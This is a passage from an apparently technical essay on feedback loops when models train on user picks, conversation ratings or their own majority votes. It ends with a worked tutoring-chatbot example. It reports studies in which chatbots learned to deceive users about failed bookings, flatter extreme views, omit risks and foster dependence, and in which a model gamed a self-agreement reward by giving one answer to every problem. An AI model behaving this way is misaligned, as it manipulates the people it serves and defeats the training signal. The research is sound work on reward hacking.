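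### When the model changes what people like

All of these results assume that tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues let them move. They describe each output by a list of features, $\varphi(x)$, and the users' current taste by a matching list of weights, $w_t$. An output's reward is the dot product $w_t\cdot\varphi(x)$, and users pick each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\tau w_t\cdot\varphi(x)}$, where a larger $\tau$ means more decisive picks. Each round applies two rules:

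$$p_{t+1} = \eta\,c_t + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The first rule updates the model's output distribution, $p_t$. A share $\eta$ of its training data consists of picked outputs, whose distribution is $c_t$, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The second rule moves the users' taste a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. (The full version also prevents $w_t$ from growing longer than 1.)

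Suppose there are two styles, plain and vivid, with many candidates, $\tau = 5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and no reference data. Users start with weights of 0.55 for plain and 0.45 for vivid. If the model starts with an even split, after five rounds plain writing makes up 99% of its output and the gap between the weights has grown from 0.10 to 0.35.

If only 1% of the model's output is plain at the start, vivid writing takes over, even though users initially prefer plain writing. They see so much vivid writing that they come to prefer it after a single round, before plain writing has had time to spread. If their tastes were fixed, plain writing would eventually take over instead.

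Wei and colleagues illustrated this lock-in by retraining an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, with simulated users. When the users initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially liked cats, cats came to dominate instead.

These runs mainly show what curation does when tastes are nearly fixed, because $\beta$ was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of the original taste remained. In further runs with other values of $\beta$, tastes changed at different speeds, but one kind of image still took over.

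This loop is a case of auto-induced shift, because the model's outputs change the users' tastes, which affect later picks. In the second example, vivid writing wins because of that change. But under these rules, outputs aren't selected for being better than others at changing tastes, because every output affects tastes with the same strength and the same users judge all the candidates.

Two vivid phrasings may be equally appealing, even though one is much better at giving readers a taste for vivid writing. Once their taste has changed, readers pick both phrasings equally often, so the more persuasive one gains no advantage. It would gain one if it created a taste for itself alone, or if each phrasing had its own group of readers. Readers would then pick the more persuasive phrasing more often, and the loop would reveal an incentive to steer their taste.

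Reference data help with the change in users here because users' tastes follow whatever the image model shows them, so varied outputs keep tastes varied. When reference images made up 90% of the training data, the ten kinds of object stayed close to equally common whether users initially liked aeroplanes or cats. In the writing assistant example, by contrast, an archive can't stop users from writing more blandly.

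Wei and colleagues' proof that the starting point stops mattering requires a very conservative condition. It never allows a synthetic share above one sixth, and with $\tau = 5$, the value in their experiment, the share must be below about one in ten billion. The experiment used 10%, so the theorem doesn't cover its success.

The two-style example gives a more practical threshold. If the reference data contain equal amounts of both styles, an even split is stable only when the reference share is above $\tau/(\tau+2)$, which is 71% for $\tau = 5$. With the same $\tau$ and a reference share of 50%, the split settles at 73 to 27 in favour of whichever style started ahead.

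A developer can use less reference data by choosing it to protect the categories at risk. In one test, users initially liked aeroplanes, and the goal was to keep four of the ten kinds of object above 8% each. After 20 rounds, all four were below 8% with 50% evenly mixed reference data, but all four stayed above 8% with 33% reference data chosen to protect them. Using the chosen data cost about two thirds as much as using 80% evenly mixed data, at the prices the researchers assumed.

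### What adds an incentive to change the user

If training credits each message only with its own rating, it doesn't reward the message for its effect on the person's later ratings. That protection disappears if training credits every message with the conversation's total rating.

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in this way. They generated about 128,000 opening prompts covering 28 kinds of situation, and had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot learned to imitate the 1/16 of conversations with the highest average ratings and to avoid the 1/16 with the lowest. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot for the next round.

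| Setting | Turns | What the chatbot learned | Why ratings rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Encourage harmful habits | Some users already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree with extreme views | Users already held the views |
| Booking a trip or event | 2 | Hide a failed booking or talk the user out of it | Users didn't know about the failure, or changed their plans |
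| Advice about a risky action | 2 | Leave out the risks | More users took the action, and the simulation gave them a good experience |

Only the advice setting clearly rewards the chatbot for changing the user. The booking setting is mixed, because the chatbot can earn a good rating immediately by lying, but it can also talk someone out of a trip, which changes what they want before they rate the next message.

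Williams and colleagues found that mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The added examples also improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. In the therapy setting with 2% vulnerable users, the trained chatbot's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

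The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to discourage users from booking. Both remedies changed the training examples, but the ratings still rewarded influence. In the taste-drift loop, by contrast, users choose from the current model's outputs, so reference data that keep those outputs varied also counteract the drift in tastes.

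Choosing between versions of a chat model by retention adds a longer-term incentive. Suppose two versions get identical ratings for each message, but one makes its users more dependent on it. After three months, 70% of its users are still active, compared with 60% for the other version, so selecting by retention favours the version that creates dependence. This choice is an outer loop that rewards a version for three months of influence on its users, even if each version trained only on single-message ratings.

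Single-message ratings can also mislead if different groups of people rate each version. Suppose half of a service's users approve of 90% of messages and the other half approve of 50%, for an average of 70%. If one version drives away half of the harder-to-please users, its average rises to 77% even though its messages are no better. That version would score worse on retention. To avoid both problems, a company could have new users rate messages from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.

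### Models that choose their own training answers

In *consistency training*, the model helps choose its own training data. For example, it might write several answers to a question and train on the one it considers most probable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of this general kind on 108 models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, that they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

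| Misbehaviour | Runs | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 175 | 63% |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 160 | 72% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 173 | 50% |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 174 | 25% |

These changes could come from selecting better or worse answers among the candidates for each prompt, or from the self-written answers as a whole differing from the model's usual outputs. Africa and Mani separated the two by reducing the number of candidates to one, which leaves nothing to select. Loophole-seeking still fell about as much as it did with several candidates, or fell further. Higher- and lower-scoring candidates also misbehaved at nearly the same rate, so selecting by score could not have had much effect.

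Selection did seem to affect how often models confirmed wrong answers. In another control, models were trained on one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the likeliest next word, with no scoring or selection. Confirmation of wrong answers fell by only 0.7 percentage points, whereas it usually rose under the consistency methods. That rise was concentrated in models without prior instruction training. Among the Llama models, it averaged 19.8 points in those without such training, while those with it barely changed.

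These controls serve the same purpose as choosing a survivor at random from the ten Gaussian chains. They keep the training on self-written text but remove the link between an answer's score and its use. But the experiment covers a single round of consistency training, so it doesn't show whether the changes would compound or whether any method would reward influence on later rounds.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

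Reinforcement learning can turn agreement into an explicit reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches the majority}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

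At first, the model improved about as quickly as one trained with the true answers. On a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had started producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

A model's reasoning can remain sound while its final answer becomes wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts gave the same answer.

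Rewarding answers that match the majority gives the model an incentive to change the labels. The same answers determine the majority, so the model can raise its score by making the majority easier to match. Giving the same answer to every problem does this, even on problems the model has never seen. The votes and the reward come from the same training step, so making the learner myopic would not remove the incentive.

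Shafayat and colleagues removed the feedback from the model to its labels by taking a majority vote from the original model once and keeping those labels fixed. Training then remained stable, with accuracy comparable to that reached with changing labels. Fixing the labels doesn't correct any of the wrong ones, so wrong labels alone can't explain the collapse.

When the labels change, which answer wins depends partly on chance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof that, in an idealised case, the answer with the highest starting probability goes to 100%, whether or not it is right. But Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that an answer that starts slightly behind can win when there are few votes. In one simulated example with eight votes per step, the answer that started second won 30% of the time.

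They also trained language models on multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as the winner once its probability reached 95%. In their longer runs, 1,792 questions had a winner, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them. In this setting, sampling error helps determine which answer wins and the reward then makes that result permanent, so a team could find evidence of both chance and incentive in the same loop.

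More votes reduce the role of chance but don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), taking more votes made training steadier. But on a hard mathematics contest, where a small model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, agreement among its answers approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing failure and proposes weighting the votes by an outside check, which the model can't satisfy just by repeating the same answer.

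Majority rewards often work despite this, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why. A training step combines updates from many problems. Wrong majorities on unrelated problems push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while the useful parts of the updates share a direction. The overall direction of the update stayed the same when they flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, but was lost when they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length.

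Answering 0 to everything is a shared error, so it wouldn't cancel out in this way. Cancellation also depends on many different problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail when a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate. This helps reconcile their result with the permanent wrong answers that Hwang and colleagues found, since Hwang's team trained its models repeatedly on sets of at most 64 questions.

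### Classifying a chat product

Suppose a company updates its tutoring chatbot in four ways. Every month, it trains the chatbot on replies that students picked from pairs of drafts. It also uses reinforcement learning on the total rating of each conversation, and on majority votes for math problems without answer keys. Every quarter, it tests two versions on separate groups of students and ships the one that keeps more subscribers. Over a year, the chatbot's replies become shorter and more alike.

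The company can ask three questions about each process:

1. Who or what makes the choice, and would the replies still narrow if the choice were random?
2. Have the chatbot's outputs changed whoever or whatever makes the choice?
3. Do the competing replies or versions differ in how much they caused that change, and does the choice favour the one that caused more?

| Process | Has the chatbot changed the chooser? | Does the choice reward that change? | Test |
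|---|---|---|---|
| Picks between two drafts | Yes, if students get used to short replies | Mostly no, because the same student sees both drafts | Have new students pick |
| Conversation ratings | Yes, if an early reply changes the student | Yes, because the early reply shares credit for later ratings | Credit each reply only with its own rating |
| Majority votes | Yes, because its own answers are the votes | Yes, within the same step | Fix the labels and check accuracy on problems with known answers |
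| Version choice by retention | Yes, over three months | Yes, because each version has its own students | Compare both groups with students who don't use the chatbot |

If the replies keep narrowing when the company picks drafts at random and turns off the other three processes, it should look for small samples or biased sampling. If random selection stops the narrowing, the company can compare which replies new and regular students choose. Similar choices would suggest that students liked short replies from the start, which is ordinary curation. If only regular students prefer short replies, the chatbot has probably changed their taste, although impatient students may also be more likely to stay. The company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some students to use the chatbot and others to wait a month.

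Adding varied replies by human tutors to the monthly training set would counteract the narrowing caused by the picks, and perhaps the change in taste too. But the quarterly choice would still favour a version that makes students dependent. Shuffling the retention figures isn't a practical test of that choice, because four decisions a year are too few to reveal a pattern. The company could instead give both groups of students problems to solve without the chatbot. If the version with better retention leaves students less able to solve them, the company is probably rewarding dependence and should stop choosing by retention alone.
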